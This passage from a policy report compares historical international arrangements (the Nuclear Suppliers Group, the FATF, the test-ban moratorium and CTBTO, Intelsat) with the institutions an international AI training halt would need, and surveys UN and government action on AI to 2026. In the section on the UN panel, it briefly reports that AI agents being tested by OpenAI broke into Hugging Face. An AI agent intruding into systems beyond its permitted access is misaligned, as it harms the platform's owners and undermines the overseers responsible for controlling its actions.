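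The Council had hoped that the tribunal would discourage further crimes. In July 1995, more than two years after Resolution 827, Bosnian Serb forces killed about 8,000 men and boys at Srebrenica. The tribunal had not yet tried anybody, and we cannot know whether a working court with several leaders already in custody would have prevented the killings.

The Yugoslavia tribunal was eventually much more successful. Ratko Mladić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces, evaded arrest for sixteen years before police in Serbia caught him in May 2011. After Goran Hadžić was arrested two months later, none of the 161 people the tribunal had indicted was still at large, according to an ICTY timeline. The tribunal closed in 2017, though a small successor body, the IRMCT, was still finishing its work in late 2025 (IRMCT, 2025).

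Such delays harm a criminal court less than they would harm most other bodies, because a trial still has value many years after the crime. An AI halt agency would need to stop a forbidden training run before it finished.

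## The Nuclear Suppliers Group and other clubs of governments

Like the Yugoslavia tribunal, a club of governments needs no ratification. The club's members make no legally binding promises to each other, so there is nothing to ratify. Each government announces a policy and carries it out under its own laws.

The members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) set common conditions for selling nuclear technology abroad. Its seven founders agreed on common rules within nine months of their first meeting. But the rules became public only 45 months after the nuclear test that prompted them. By then the group had stopped meeting, and it did not meet again until 1991.

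### Seven governments in London

On 18 May 1974 India set off a nuclear device. A Canadian research reactor had helped produce the plutonium, and the United States had supplied heavy water for India's programme. Stewart (2025) notes that the reactor was not under international inspection, partly because Canada had agreed to supply it before the IAEA existed. His paper, *Finally a functional regime*, uses newly opened British archives to trace what followed.

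Nuclear exporters already had a forum, the Zangger Committee, which was finishing a list of equipment that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty should sell only under IAEA inspection. France, a major exporter, had refused to sign the treaty and would not join a committee tied to it. American officials worried that France would undercut anyone who followed stricter rules.

In August 1974 Henry Kissinger, the US Secretary of State, decided to approach the Soviet Union and France about a new group. His advisers had offered him two options, a large, well-publicized conference or a quiet meeting of the most advanced nuclear states, and he chose the quiet meeting. The documents are in the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014).

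| Stage | Date | Time since India's test |
|---|---|---|
| The United States sends its proposals to six other governments | November 1974 | 6 months |
| First meeting in London | 23 April 1975 | 11 months |
| The seven finish a text | November 1975 | 18 months |
| They tell each other they will follow it | January 1976 | 20 months |
| Fifteen governments adopt the guidelines | 21 September 1977 | 40 months |
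| The IAEA publishes them | February 1978 | 45 months |
| Full meetings resume | March 1991 | almost 17 years |
| Members adopt controls on dual-use goods | 3 April 1992 | almost 18 years |

The seven were the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. The date of their first meeting comes from *Memorandum From David Elliott and Jan Lodal*, which the two White House officials wrote shortly afterwards. The National Security Archive gives the date as 25 April.

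The club published its rules 45 months after India's test, the event that prompted its creation. That is very close to the 44 months between Eisenhower's speech and the IAEA statute's entry into force, but Eisenhower's speech was a proposal. Counting from the American proposals instead of the test, the club agreed common rules after about 14 months and published them after 39.

The seven governments could also apply the rules before anyone published them. *Overview of Nuclear Export Policies of Major Foreign Supplier Nations* (Llylander, 1977), a study for the US Congress's auditors, describes governments notifying one another in January 1976 that they intended to follow certain common policies unilaterally. These notifications are a club's closest equivalent to a treaty's entry into force, and by this measure the NSG was about three times as fast as the IAEA.

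The group spent most of the next two years bringing in eight more governments, including three Soviet allies. The text changed little in that time, and the 1975 draft already contained the main provisions of the published version.

### What France would accept

The United States needed France in the group because West Germany and Japan were unlikely to join without it. French officials did not want developing countries to accuse them of joining a cartel. To win France over, Kissinger promised in April 1975 that the group would decide everything by consensus, exempt contracts already signed from its decisions, and keep its meetings confidential.

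French officials predicted that such a group would agree only to what its least willing member would accept, and the American negotiator agreed that such efforts work that way. After the first meeting, Elliott and Lodal reported that the other governments would not accept stricter conditions than France did, regardless of their own views on those conditions.

Under the guidelines, a government buying listed equipment had to protect it against theft, let the IAEA inspect it, and promise not to use it for a nuclear explosive. Suppliers were to "exercise restraint" in selling the means to enrich uranium or to reprocess used fuel to extract plutonium.

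The main omission was full-scope safeguards, meaning IAEA inspection of all nuclear activities in the buyer's country, not just the imported equipment. Canada and the United Kingdom wanted to require them, and the United States supported this in principle. France refused because the requirement would have imposed the main duty of a treaty it had declined to sign. Kissinger did not press the point for fear of losing France's participation.

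The guidelines also did not block two worrying sales. France had contracted to supply Pakistan with a reprocessing plant, and West Germany was selling Brazil both enrichment and reprocessing technology in a deal that Llylander valued at up to $4 billion. *Memorandum From David Elliott and John Marcum* told the White House that the guidelines would not prevent sales like the one to Brazil. But it judged that the talks had made both exporters more cautious, and reported that France had decided to sell no more reprocessing technology. France later dropped the Pakistani sale after separate pressure from Washington.

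### Thirteen years without a full meeting

Jimmy Carter became US president in January 1977 and concentrated on stopping reprocessing. His administration moved much of the argument into a separate international study of nuclear fuel. Joseph Nye, the official in charge of the policy, later told Stewart that this had sidelined the question of full-scope safeguards. France argued that further meetings would alarm developing countries and talked of leaving the group. Members agreed to publish the guidelines at their September 1977 meeting. After that, only a working group met, in 1978.

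Tadeusz Strulak, a Polish ambassador who chaired the group's 1992 meeting, instead attributes the long gap to the commercial interests of suppliers who did not want stricter conditions (*The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, 1993). He doubts that the Cold War was responsible, since governments on both sides tried to revive the group. Stewart's account better explains why the meetings stopped, because several governments, including the Soviet one, wanted to continue. Strulak's account fits the 1980s, when some exporters had adopted full-scope safeguards on their own and others could still sell to the customers those exporters turned away.

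Pakistan took advantage of the gaps in the rules by buying many of the parts for its uranium-enrichment centrifuges as "dual-use" goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary uses. Inverters, for example, control the electricity supply to motors and are common in industry, but centrifuges need ones that run at an unusually high frequency. British officials knew as early as 1976 that Pakistan might be looking for them. The United Kingdom did not decide to restrict their export until October 1978, and Pakistan had working centrifuges that year. The British government then had to approach eleven other countries that made inverters or might be able to.

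Stewart thinks the NSG would probably have coordinated such controls if it had kept meeting. But the British had other reasons to avoid the group. They feared that the Soviet Union would exploit the information to gain influence in Pakistan, and they knew that France preferred informal contacts. Governments may be reluctant to share intelligence with a club that includes their rivals.

The group met again in The Hague in March 1991, with 26 governments present. Stewart names the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme as the main reason for the meeting. But IAEA inspectors didn't make their first postwar visit to Iraq until May, so their findings explain the speed of the later negotiations better than the decision to meet. According to Strulak, suppliers were already coming to favour tighter controls at the end of 1990, and the Gulf War made the need seem urgent.

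The negotiations took about a year. In the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *1992 Public statement Warsaw* (1992), 27 governments announced controls on about 65 dual-use items and, at last, a common policy of requiring full-scope safeguards. France had by then decided to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which removed its earlier objection. The dual-use controls took effect on 1 January 1993.

Stewart argues that the NSG became a functional body only at this point, nearly two decades after it began. That is a little harsh, because members applied the 1978 guidelines throughout the gap, and a dozen more governments adopted them. But for almost eighteen years after India's test, the group had no common controls on the kind of goods Pakistan and Iraq were buying.

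### Rules without an inspectorate

The NSG now has 48 members. It describes how it works in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). The full group meets once a year and decides by consensus. Its guidelines are not legally binding, and it has no secretariat or general budget. Japan's diplomatic mission in Vienna keeps the records and arranges meetings, the United States runs a system for sharing information, and Germany hosts the website.

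Each government decides on its own exports. Suppose a German company wants to sell a precision machine tool to a buyer that German officials suspect of working on a bomb. Germany refuses the export licence under German law and notifies the other members. If the buyer then tries a Swiss company, the Swiss government is supposed to consult Germany before approving the sale. Switzerland can still approve it, and the group cannot overrule that decision.

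As with the Yugoslavia tribunal, some governments still needed new laws. The IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines* (1978) made the guidelines public as a set of letters. In three of the letters, Belgium, Japan and Switzerland said they could not yet fully apply the rules on transferring technology because they lacked the necessary legislation.

The NSG also didn't need its own inspectors, because its central rule was that a buyer must accept inspection by the IAEA. When the members agreed to require this in 1975, the IAEA had already spent more than a decade learning to carry out inspections. A club of governments that wanted to require inspection of data centres would first have to find someone able to do it.

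### Which parts of an AI halt a club could manage

A club like the NSG could carry out the export ban in MIRI's draft agreement without setting up an agency. Its members would agree on a list of products, license sales under their own laws and warn each other about suspicious buyers. Only a handful of countries make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them, so a small group could control most of the supply.

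Members could also agree on a common limit for training runs, and each could impose it on its own companies. They would have to revise their technical rules faster than the NSG does, because better algorithms could make a limit on training out of date within a year or two. The NSG's last fundamental review of its control lists started in 2010 and took three years to produce 54 amendments.

But members would have no way to check that the others were complying. The NSG has never faced this problem, because it does not require its nuclear-armed members to give anything up at home. The 1970s guidelines covered only sales to countries without nuclear weapons. One of Britain's aims in 1975 was to keep its status as a nuclear power unaffected, and in the early 1990s its defence ministry worried that the dual-use rules might make it harder to buy parts for British weapons.

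The United States and the Soviet Union both belonged to the NSG during the Cold War, when the group was secret, but their aim was to restrict other countries rather than each other. This makes the NSG a less encouraging precedent for cooperation between rivals than their joint membership suggests.

The United States and China could in principle invite each other's inspectors by political commitment alone. But either could withdraw the invitation immediately, whereas leaving the agreement that MIRI proposes would take a year.

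### Missiles

The Missile Technology Control Regime uses the same method as the NSG. In November 1982 President Reagan told officials to look for ways to limit missile exports. Talks followed with Canada, France, West Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom, and the seven governments announced the regime on 16 April 1987. They were all allies and the regime needed no ratification, but the process still took more than four years. One difficulty is that a rocket built to launch satellites can also carry a warhead, so controls on missiles also affect space industries.

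According to VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material*, the Missile Technology Control Regime is meant to limit the spread of missiles and other unmanned systems that could deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Members are supposed to be most reluctant to sell complete systems that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres.

There is no equivalent of the IAEA for missiles to inspect what buyers do with their imports. The regime also has little influence over exporters outside it. North Korea never joined, and sold missiles or missile technology to Iran and Pakistan. A chip club would have the same problem with any outside country that learned to make advanced chips, though such chips are much harder to copy than an old Soviet missile.

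### Money laundering and public lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has gone further than the other two clubs in checking on its members. The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, created it at a summit in Paris in July 1989 to fight money laundering, the disguising of the proceeds of crime. By April 1990, nine months later, it had issued forty recommendations, including requiring banks to identify their customers. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) presents the FATF as one of several models for governing AI because it sets common standards and promotes their consistent use. Microsoft would be subject to any such standards for AI.

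The FATF has a small secretariat in Paris but no treaty, so it cannot legally compel a government to do anything. It relies on peer review:

1. A team of experts, mostly officials from other governments, reads the country's laws and visits to question its regulators, police and banks.
2. The team rates the country on each recommendation and on how well its system works in practice.
3. The members discuss the report, adopt it and publish it.
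4. A country with serious failings gets time to correct them. If it doesn't, the FATF can put it on a public list.

The FATF now keeps two lists. Countries on the "grey list" have agreed to a plan for correcting their failings, and the FATF monitors their progress. It asks all governments to apply extra checks to countries on the "black list" and, in the worst cases, to take countermeasures against them. Banks abroad become warier of customers from a listed country, which makes trade and borrowing harder. Governments therefore have a strong reason to change their laws even though no court can order them to.

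The FATF published its first public list in June 2000, almost eleven years after its creation and long after its recommendations. The list named fifteen countries and territories, including Russia, which tightened its laws and became a member in 2003.

Peer review has less effect on the most powerful members. Banks can avoid a small country much more easily than they can avoid the dollar. In 2016 reviewers gave the United States the lowest rating on one recommendation, because its authorities often could not find out who really owned American companies. The FATF did not put the United States on either list, and Congress did not pass a law to fix the problem until January 2021.

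Public reviews could help an AI halt by showing which governments had passed the necessary laws and trained enough officials to enforce them. A full review takes more than a year, which would be far too slow to catch a forbidden training run. The reviewers also depend heavily on what the host government shows them.

### Outsiders, exceptions and vetoes

Secrecy helped the NSG's founders agree, but it made other countries suspicious. According to a 1977 newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, governments did not officially admit that the group existed until its work was well under way. By then leaks to the press had made it look like a cartel of rich countries. Members published the guidelines partly to counter that impression.

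One of France's main arguments against further meetings was that they might add to this resentment among developing countries. In its 2026 account, the group acknowledges that outsiders still accuse it of withholding the benefits of nuclear technology and imposing requirements they had no part in writing. It replies that it aims to prevent the spread of weapons while making peaceful trade easier. A club that denied other countries AI chips could expect a similar reaction, and probably a stronger one if its members kept the most capable AI systems for themselves.

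The NSG waived its strictest rule for India after the United States, its most powerful member, pressed for an exemption so that it could trade with India. India had nuclear weapons, remained outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and did not accept full-scope safeguards, so the 1992 policy ruled out most nuclear sales to it. Several smaller members, including Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, resisted the exemption but eventually gave way. In September 2008 the group agreed to allow sales to India's civilian plants, even though it had been founded in response to an Indian nuclear test.

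In return for the exemption, India promised to separate its civilian and military plants, put the civilian ones under IAEA inspection, control its own exports and continue its pause in nuclear testing. Even so, the National Security Archive says the exception "haunts the nonproliferation regime". The exemption shows how easily a club can relax its rules, because members needed only one decision and no treaty amendment. In an AI halt, any government that wanted permission for one large training run could cite it as a precedent.

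Getting consensus for a stricter rule is harder. After 1992, the members discussed exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology for much of the next two decades before they agreed on more than "restraint". New members also need the agreement of all current members, according to FAS. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that India and Pakistan have both applied, and that the group has refused each time because neither belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China has led the opposition to admitting India.

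China joined the NSG in 2004 and later supplied more reactors to Pakistan, which does not accept full-scope safeguards. China said an agreement made before it joined covered the sales. The United States disputed this, but the group decides by consensus, so it could not rule against China without China's consent. In an AI club run the same way, the United States and China could each block a ruling against it if the other accused it of cheating.

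## Starting before a treaty is in force: the nuclear test ban and Intelsat

Political commitments like those behind the Nuclear Suppliers Group can also take the place of a treaty while governments negotiate it. In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing nuclear weapons within eleven weeks of an American offer, with no treaty and no inspectors. The halt lasted almost three years. Then the treaty talks failed and all three resumed testing.

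Two later attempts to start early lasted longer. The preparatory body for the 1996 nuclear test-ban treaty has built a worldwide monitoring network, although the treaty has never entered into force. Intelsat, an international organization for communications satellites, had its first satellite in orbit nearly eight years before its permanent agreement took effect.

### The testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961

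The three nuclear powers carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958, and the radioactive fallout alarmed people around the world. At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its tests, which put pressure on the United States to respond. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces what followed through declassified American documents.

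Scientists from both sides met in Geneva that summer to work out whether anyone could verify a ban. They concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground ones down to five kilotons. They left unclear who would staff the posts and who would decide when a suspicious tremor justified an on-site inspection.

On 22 August, the day after the scientists finished, President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for one year from the start of treaty negotiations, provided the Soviet Union did not test either. In his *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958), he said American negotiators would be ready by 31 October.

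All three countries hurried to finish tests before that date. The United States and Britain stopped on time, but the Soviet Union set off two more explosions, on 1 and 3 November. Eisenhower could have ended the moratorium in its first week by insisting on his own condition. Instead, on 7 November, he issued a *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), saying that the Soviet tests had released the United States from its offer but that it would hold off testing for the time being anyway. The Soviet Union then stopped too.

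The halt was quick partly because each government ran its own weapons programme and could order it to stop testing. Private companies do most of the leading AI development, so a government would first need the legal power to stop them.

The three powers could also start without inspectors because they could detect one another's larger tests from abroad. According to Time's *Nuclear Tests Stop*, the Western commitment depended on Western monitoring detecting no Soviet explosions. A training run doesn't shake the ground or release fallout, so a similar pledge about AI would be harder to check.

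The pledges weakened over time. The New Zealand Press Association's *Atom Tests* reported that in August 1959 the Soviet government promised not to test unless the West did. The American pledge expired at the end of that year. Eisenhower's *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959) announced that the United States now considered itself free to test, but would give notice first. The promise to give notice was the only American commitment for the last twenty months of the halt.

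He added that weapons research and laboratory experiments would continue. A pause in AI training would leave a similar gap unless it also restricted research, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does.

### Why the talks failed

The negotiators spent most of their time on inspection. The United States wanted inspectors to visit the site of any tremor that might have been a test. The Soviet Union wanted a veto over these visits and wanted the host country to supply most of the staff at the control posts. It eventually dropped the demand for a veto, but by then new American data, which turned out to be wrong, suggested that the Geneva scientists had been too optimistic about telling underground tests from earthquakes.

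By the spring of 1960 the two sides were close to agreeing to ban all tests except small underground ones, which they would put under a further moratorium. They still had to settle how long that moratorium would last and how many inspections each country would accept. A summit in Paris that May might have settled both questions, but that chance was lost when the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory on 1 May.

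The United States and Britain put forward a complete draft treaty on 18 April 1961. Menzies, the Australian prime minister, said in *Statement by the Prime Minister* that it offered the Soviet bloc as many seats as the West on the commission that would run the inspections. The Soviet negotiators showed little interest. The White House (1961) later accused Moscow of abandoning serious talks so that it could test again. That was a public statement by one side in the dispute, but a secret American intelligence estimate also concluded that the Soviet Union had lost interest by early spring.

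*Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961), an estimate published by the US State Department, says Soviet military leaders wanted tests for several purposes, most urgently missile defence. Soviet leaders probably expected the United States to resume testing first and take the blame. When it did not, and the West stood firm in a crisis over Berlin, they decided to resume testing themselves, probably in late July. They had been preparing test sites for many months. The estimate leaves open whether the Soviet Union had tested secretly during the moratorium.

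The Soviet Union announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing, and did so on 1 September. It carried out 31 tests in three months, including the largest explosion in history, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The United States resumed underground tests in mid-September and atmospheric tests the following April.

Negotiators later narrowed the dispute over inspections to a few visits a year. The Americans had started at 20 and were willing to consider five or six, while Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, hinted at two or three. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". A government behind in AI could have the same reason to keep inspectors out.

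The three powers eventually gave up on banning underground tests and agreed to ban all others. They signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963, within two months of a speech by President Kennedy that restarted the talks. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, but Burr and Montford point out that it also helped the arms race continue by making underground testing routine. A ban on all tests took another 33 years to negotiate.

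### A treaty that 44 states must ratify

Talks on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty ran in Geneva from 1994 to 1996, under a rule that every member had to agree. They ended without consensus, so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996, according to Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2026). The treaty opened for signature two weeks later, and 71 states signed on the first day.

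The treaty enters into force 180 days after all 44 states named in its Annex 2, which lists countries that had nuclear technology, have ratified it. This rule protects each of them from having to give up testing while a rival can still test, but it also lets any one of them stop the treaty from taking effect.

The CTBTO (2026), as the treaty's preparatory body calls itself, counted 188 signatures and 179 ratifications in July 2026. Nine of the 44 were still missing:

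- China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed but are not among the states that have ratified. Russia had ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023.
- India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed.

The test ban treaty had still not taken effect on 24 September 2026, thirty years after it opened for signature, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Tonga ratified it that summer, the most recent country to do so, but Tonga is not one of the 44 countries that must ratify the treaty before it can take effect.

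The Chemical Weapons Convention required ratification by any 65 states. Under that rule, the test ban would have entered into force long ago, though without the United States or China. The rule also created a deadline for the US Senate, which has none for the test ban because that treaty cannot enter into force until the United States ratifies it.

The drafters of an AI halt would face the same choice. They could reasonably require ratification by the United States and China, but if they also required it from every country with large data centres, any one of those countries could delay the treaty for all the others.

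### The monitoring network

The states that had signed created a Preparatory Commission on 19 November 1996, eight weeks after the treaty opened for signature. Its secretariat started work in Vienna the following March. The commission began with the same kind of job as the OPCW's preparatory commission, but the OPCW's preparations ended after four years, when its treaty took effect.

The treaty lists 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories, in 89 countries. The first went into service in 2000, and the number of certified facilities reached 300 in 2019, according to *CTBT International Monitoring System (IMS) Reaches the Milestone of 300 Certified Facilities*. A certified facility has passed the commission's technical checks. The figures below, for the end of 2025, come from the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

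| Type of facility | What it detects | Certified | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic stations | Shock waves in the ground | 155 | 170 |
| Hydroacoustic stations | Sound in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound stations | Very low sound in the air | 54 | 60 |
| Radionuclide stations | Radioactive particles and gases | 73 | 80 |
| Laboratories | Radioactivity in samples from the stations | 14 | 16 |
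| Total | | 307 | 337 |

The stations send data to Vienna, and within hours of a suspected explosion every state that has signed the treaty receives estimates of the explosion's time, place, depth and size. The network detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea has declared. The commission's former head, Lassina Zerbo, told Earth Magazine in *Beyond the bomb* that the commission was running the network "as if we were into force".

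Even governments that have not ratified the test ban treaty help run its monitoring network. The only new station certified in 2025 was in China, and the United States hosts stations too. Hosts give up little, since the stations detect explosions anywhere in the world and do not expose the host's laboratories. Monitors of an AI halt would have to work inside the host's data centres, and governments would be much less willing to allow that before ratifying a treaty.

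Most states have kept to the ban. By the CTBTO's count, countries have tested on only ten occasions since 1996, compared with more than 2,000 in the previous five decades. Only North Korea has tested this century. The treaty probably explains only part of the decline, since the United States and Russia had already stopped testing before 1996.

### What the commission cannot do

The network can detect an explosion, but a government may still deny that it was nuclear. For such cases, the treaty allows on-site inspections, in which a team searches the area for physical evidence, but no state can request one until the treaty is in force. The 51-state Executive Council that is supposed to oversee compliance does not exist yet either.

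The commission can only practise inspections. It planned a full-scale exercise in Namibia for 2026, the first since 2014, after Sri Lanka withdrew as host. Member states are still working on a draft of the inspection manual.

This gap has become more serious. In late 2025 the United States and Russia threatened to resume testing, and President Trump accused Russia and China of having already tested, which both countries deny (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). Inspectors might be able to settle this dispute, but the countries involved have not ratified the treaty that would let them in.

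The commission also has to keep paying for a system that its designers meant to be preparatory. The commission has nearly 300 staff and spends about $130 million a year. Some of the system's equipment is wearing out, and the secretariat has warned that the network cannot rely on it indefinitely. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (August 2026) described funding problems that threatened the monitoring.

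### Intelsat's interim agreement

Governments were quicker to agree on satellites. In May 1961, a month after the Soviet Union put the first person in space, Kennedy told Congress that the United States would help create a global satellite system for telephone and television. He wanted a quick success in a field where the Americans were ahead. The *Communications Satellite Act of 1962* made it national policy to build the system with other countries "as expeditiously as practicable", and set up a private company, COMSAT, to lead the work.

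| Stage | Date | Time since the US law |
|---|---|---|
| US law | 31 August 1962 | – |
| First talks, with Britain and Canada | October 1962 | 2 months |
| Interim agreement signed and in force | 20 August 1964 | just under 2 years |
| First satellite launched | April 1965 | 2 years 7 months |
| Satellites cover every inhabited continent | 1969 | about 7 years |
| Permanent agreement opens for signature | 20 August 1971 | 9 years |
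| Permanent agreement in force | February 1973 | 10 years 5 months |

Slotten's *International Governance, Organizational Standards, and the First Global Satellite Communication System* (2015) gives the date of the first talks. Most of the other dates are in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which attributes the speed partly to the choice of negotiators. The United States kept the talks out of the UN, where it expected the Soviet Union to cause delay and developing countries to demand one vote per country. It dealt with Western Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia, and the Europeans negotiated as a bloc.

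The agreement's terms also helped governments join quickly. According to the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), only two governments had to sign without reservation for it to enter into force, so it did so on the day it opened for signature. A government that needed approval at home could sign and apply the agreement provisionally, but its signature would lapse unless it either approved the agreement or applied it provisionally within nine months.

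The deadline, which had no equivalent in WHO's constitution, seems to have prompted governments to act. Ten governments sent notice of their approval in 1965, and four of those notices arrived in the last two weeks before the nine months ran out on 20 May. Brazil announced provisional application three days before the deadline, and Greece dropped its reservation the day before.

### Votes in proportion to use

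Each member of Intelsat paid a share of the costs and had the same share of the votes. Negotiators based these shares on expected use of the satellites, which they estimated from telephone traffic, and the United States got about 60 per cent. Britain also wanted weighted votes, modelled on those of the International Monetary Fund. The agreement capped the combined initial shares of later members at 17 per cent, so the United States would always keep just over half.

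The United States still needed some support for important decisions. If, at the outset, it had wanted a launch contract that every European member opposed, it would have needed the agreement of other members with at least 12.5 per cent of the votes. After sixty days of deadlock, 8.5 per cent was enough, and Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly that. The Europeans alone could therefore delay the contract but not block it permanently. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

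European governments accepted these terms because they were temporary. They expected to catch up with American technology and get a better deal later, and they did. The permanent agreement capped the American share of the votes at 40 per cent and took management of the system away from COMSAT.

Members had hoped to bring the permanent agreement into force by 1 January 1970 but missed that date by more than three years. The delay did little harm because the interim agreement stayed in force until the permanent one replaced it. Users had been making calls by satellite since 1965.

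Another reason Intelsat started early is that it took over work already under way, as WHO's Interim Commission had. COMSAT had ordered the first satellite before governments signed any agreement.

Forethought proposes Intelsat as a model for building advanced AI jointly, which is nearly the opposite of halting it. Intelsat's members got telephone lines, a return on their investment and access to the technology. They were also American allies or on good terms with Washington. The Soviet Union set up its own, much smaller system in 1971. Intelsat is therefore weak evidence that rivals could agree as quickly to give something up.

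### Interim arrangements for an AI halt

The United States and China could announce a pause in their largest training runs as quickly as the nuclear powers stopped testing, if both wanted one and had the legal power to impose it. They could also set up a preparatory body within months to train inspectors and test monitoring equipment. If they adopted Intelsat's rule, an interim agreement would take effect as soon as both had signed.

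The moratorium's weak point was that one side could prepare in secret and resume testing before the other was ready. This danger would be greater with AI, because a large data centre could finish a forbidden training run in about a day, without months of preparation. A promise to give notice, like Eisenhower's in 1959, would help only if monitors were already in place to detect a company breaking it.

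An expiry date adds a second risk, that the commitment will lapse before negotiators finish. The American pledge to suspend nuclear tests expired during the talks, whereas Intelsat's interim agreement bound its members until a permanent one replaced it. An interim AI agreement could include the same provision. Either government could still withdraw, but neither could wait for the pause to expire and then claim it had broken no promise.

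Interim terms can also make permanent ones less urgent. The 1963 treaty dealt with the fallout that had frightened the public, and governments then tested underground for decades. A pause on only the largest training runs could have a similar effect if it calmed voters while companies kept making smaller systems more capable.

The United States might also refuse to make the kind of bargain for AI that made Intelsat possible. In Intelsat, it gave up later influence for early control because it expected its lead in satellites to shrink. Forethought notes that a government that expects its lead in AI to grow has less reason to make that trade.

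## How quickly governments have acted on AI since 2023

On 12 June 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he would favour an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA. On 21 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 20 countries asked UN members to explore creating an AI institution that could set standards and enable verification. The agency was still only an idea after 39 months, about as long as the WHO took to go from being proposed to starting work.

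Governments have agreed on other things in the meantime:

| Result | Route | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | Club | UK announces a summit, June 2023 | Declaration, 1 November 2023 | 5 months | No |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Club | Summit in Seoul, May 2024 | First meeting, November 2024 | 6 months | No |
| US-China incident channel | Club | Talks in New York, 20 September 2026 | Agreement to create it, 25 September 2026 | 5 days | No |
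| Paris Declaration | Club | Joint call by 20 countries, 21 September 2026 | Signature, 9 November 2026 | 7 weeks | No |
| UN scientific panel | UN | Global Digital Compact, 22 September 2024 | Appointment of members, February 2026 | 17 months | No |
| Council of Europe convention | Treaty | Negotiations start, April 2022 | Opens for signature, 5 September 2024 | 29 months | Only on those that ratify it, once in force |

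The club-based results came fastest, but most of them are statements, which take less time to produce than an organization. None of the six gives anyone the right to inspect a data centre.

### At the United Nations

Guterres proposed a Global Digital Compact, a set of shared principles for digital technology, in September 2021, and UN members adopted it three years later. The compact committed them to set up a scientific panel on AI and to hold a regular global dialogue on AI governance. These were political commitments, because the General Assembly cannot normally bind its members.

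A group of experts appointed by Guterres published its advice a few days before the compact. The group considered a body with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, which would be much closer to an AI halt agency. It thought governments might need such a body if the risks became serious enough, but did not recommend creating one yet.

The Assembly took another eleven months to agree on the panel's details, in a resolution adopted on 26 August 2025. The panel has forty members, who serve in a personal capacity, and it covers only non-military AI. Its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can describe a danger but cannot tell governments to stop building the system that causes it. The same resolution scheduled the first global dialogue for July 2026 in Geneva and the second for 2027 in New York.

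In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. No country has a veto in the Assembly, so the panel could go ahead without American support. A body that reads research and writes reports can work without that support, but inspectors would need the United States to let them in.

On 21 September 2026, almost two years after the compact, the panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling", after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Aguirre (2026) describes the warning and other events at the UN that week in *Statement*. He heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI.

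The British government had organized a similar scientific assessment much faster. At its Bletchley summit in November 2023, governments agreed to support an international report on AI safety led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and an interim version came out in May 2024. The UK chose the chair and provided the staff, so nobody had to negotiate over forty seats. The UN panel can claim to speak for more of the world, but governments waited almost three times as long just for its members to be appointed.

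The UN Security Council first met to discuss AI on 18 July 2023. On 23 September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed it and asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. The Council can make decisions that bind every UN member, but a briefing of this kind creates no obligations.

The United States could veto anything stronger. According to Aguirre, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI on the day before the briefing, while Guterres called for "responsible pacing" in his farewell address. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had already presented a position similar to Trump's to the Security Council in September 2025.

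China presents itself as the supporter of international governance. Its foreign ministry said on 28 September that the UN should have the central role and that China was willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). In July 2025 China had also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai. But its foreign ministry described the aim as helping AI develop in a way that benefits people widely, which a government could want while still opposing a halt.

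### Singapore's suggestion of a framework convention

Singapore made the most specific suggestion for a UN treaty. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly on 26 September 2026 that governments should explore all options, including "a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". He said they might also need an institution to set common technical standards, and gave the IAEA and the UN's telecommunications agency as examples. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) also reports that President Erdoğan of Türkiye asked for a common legal framework in his own address.

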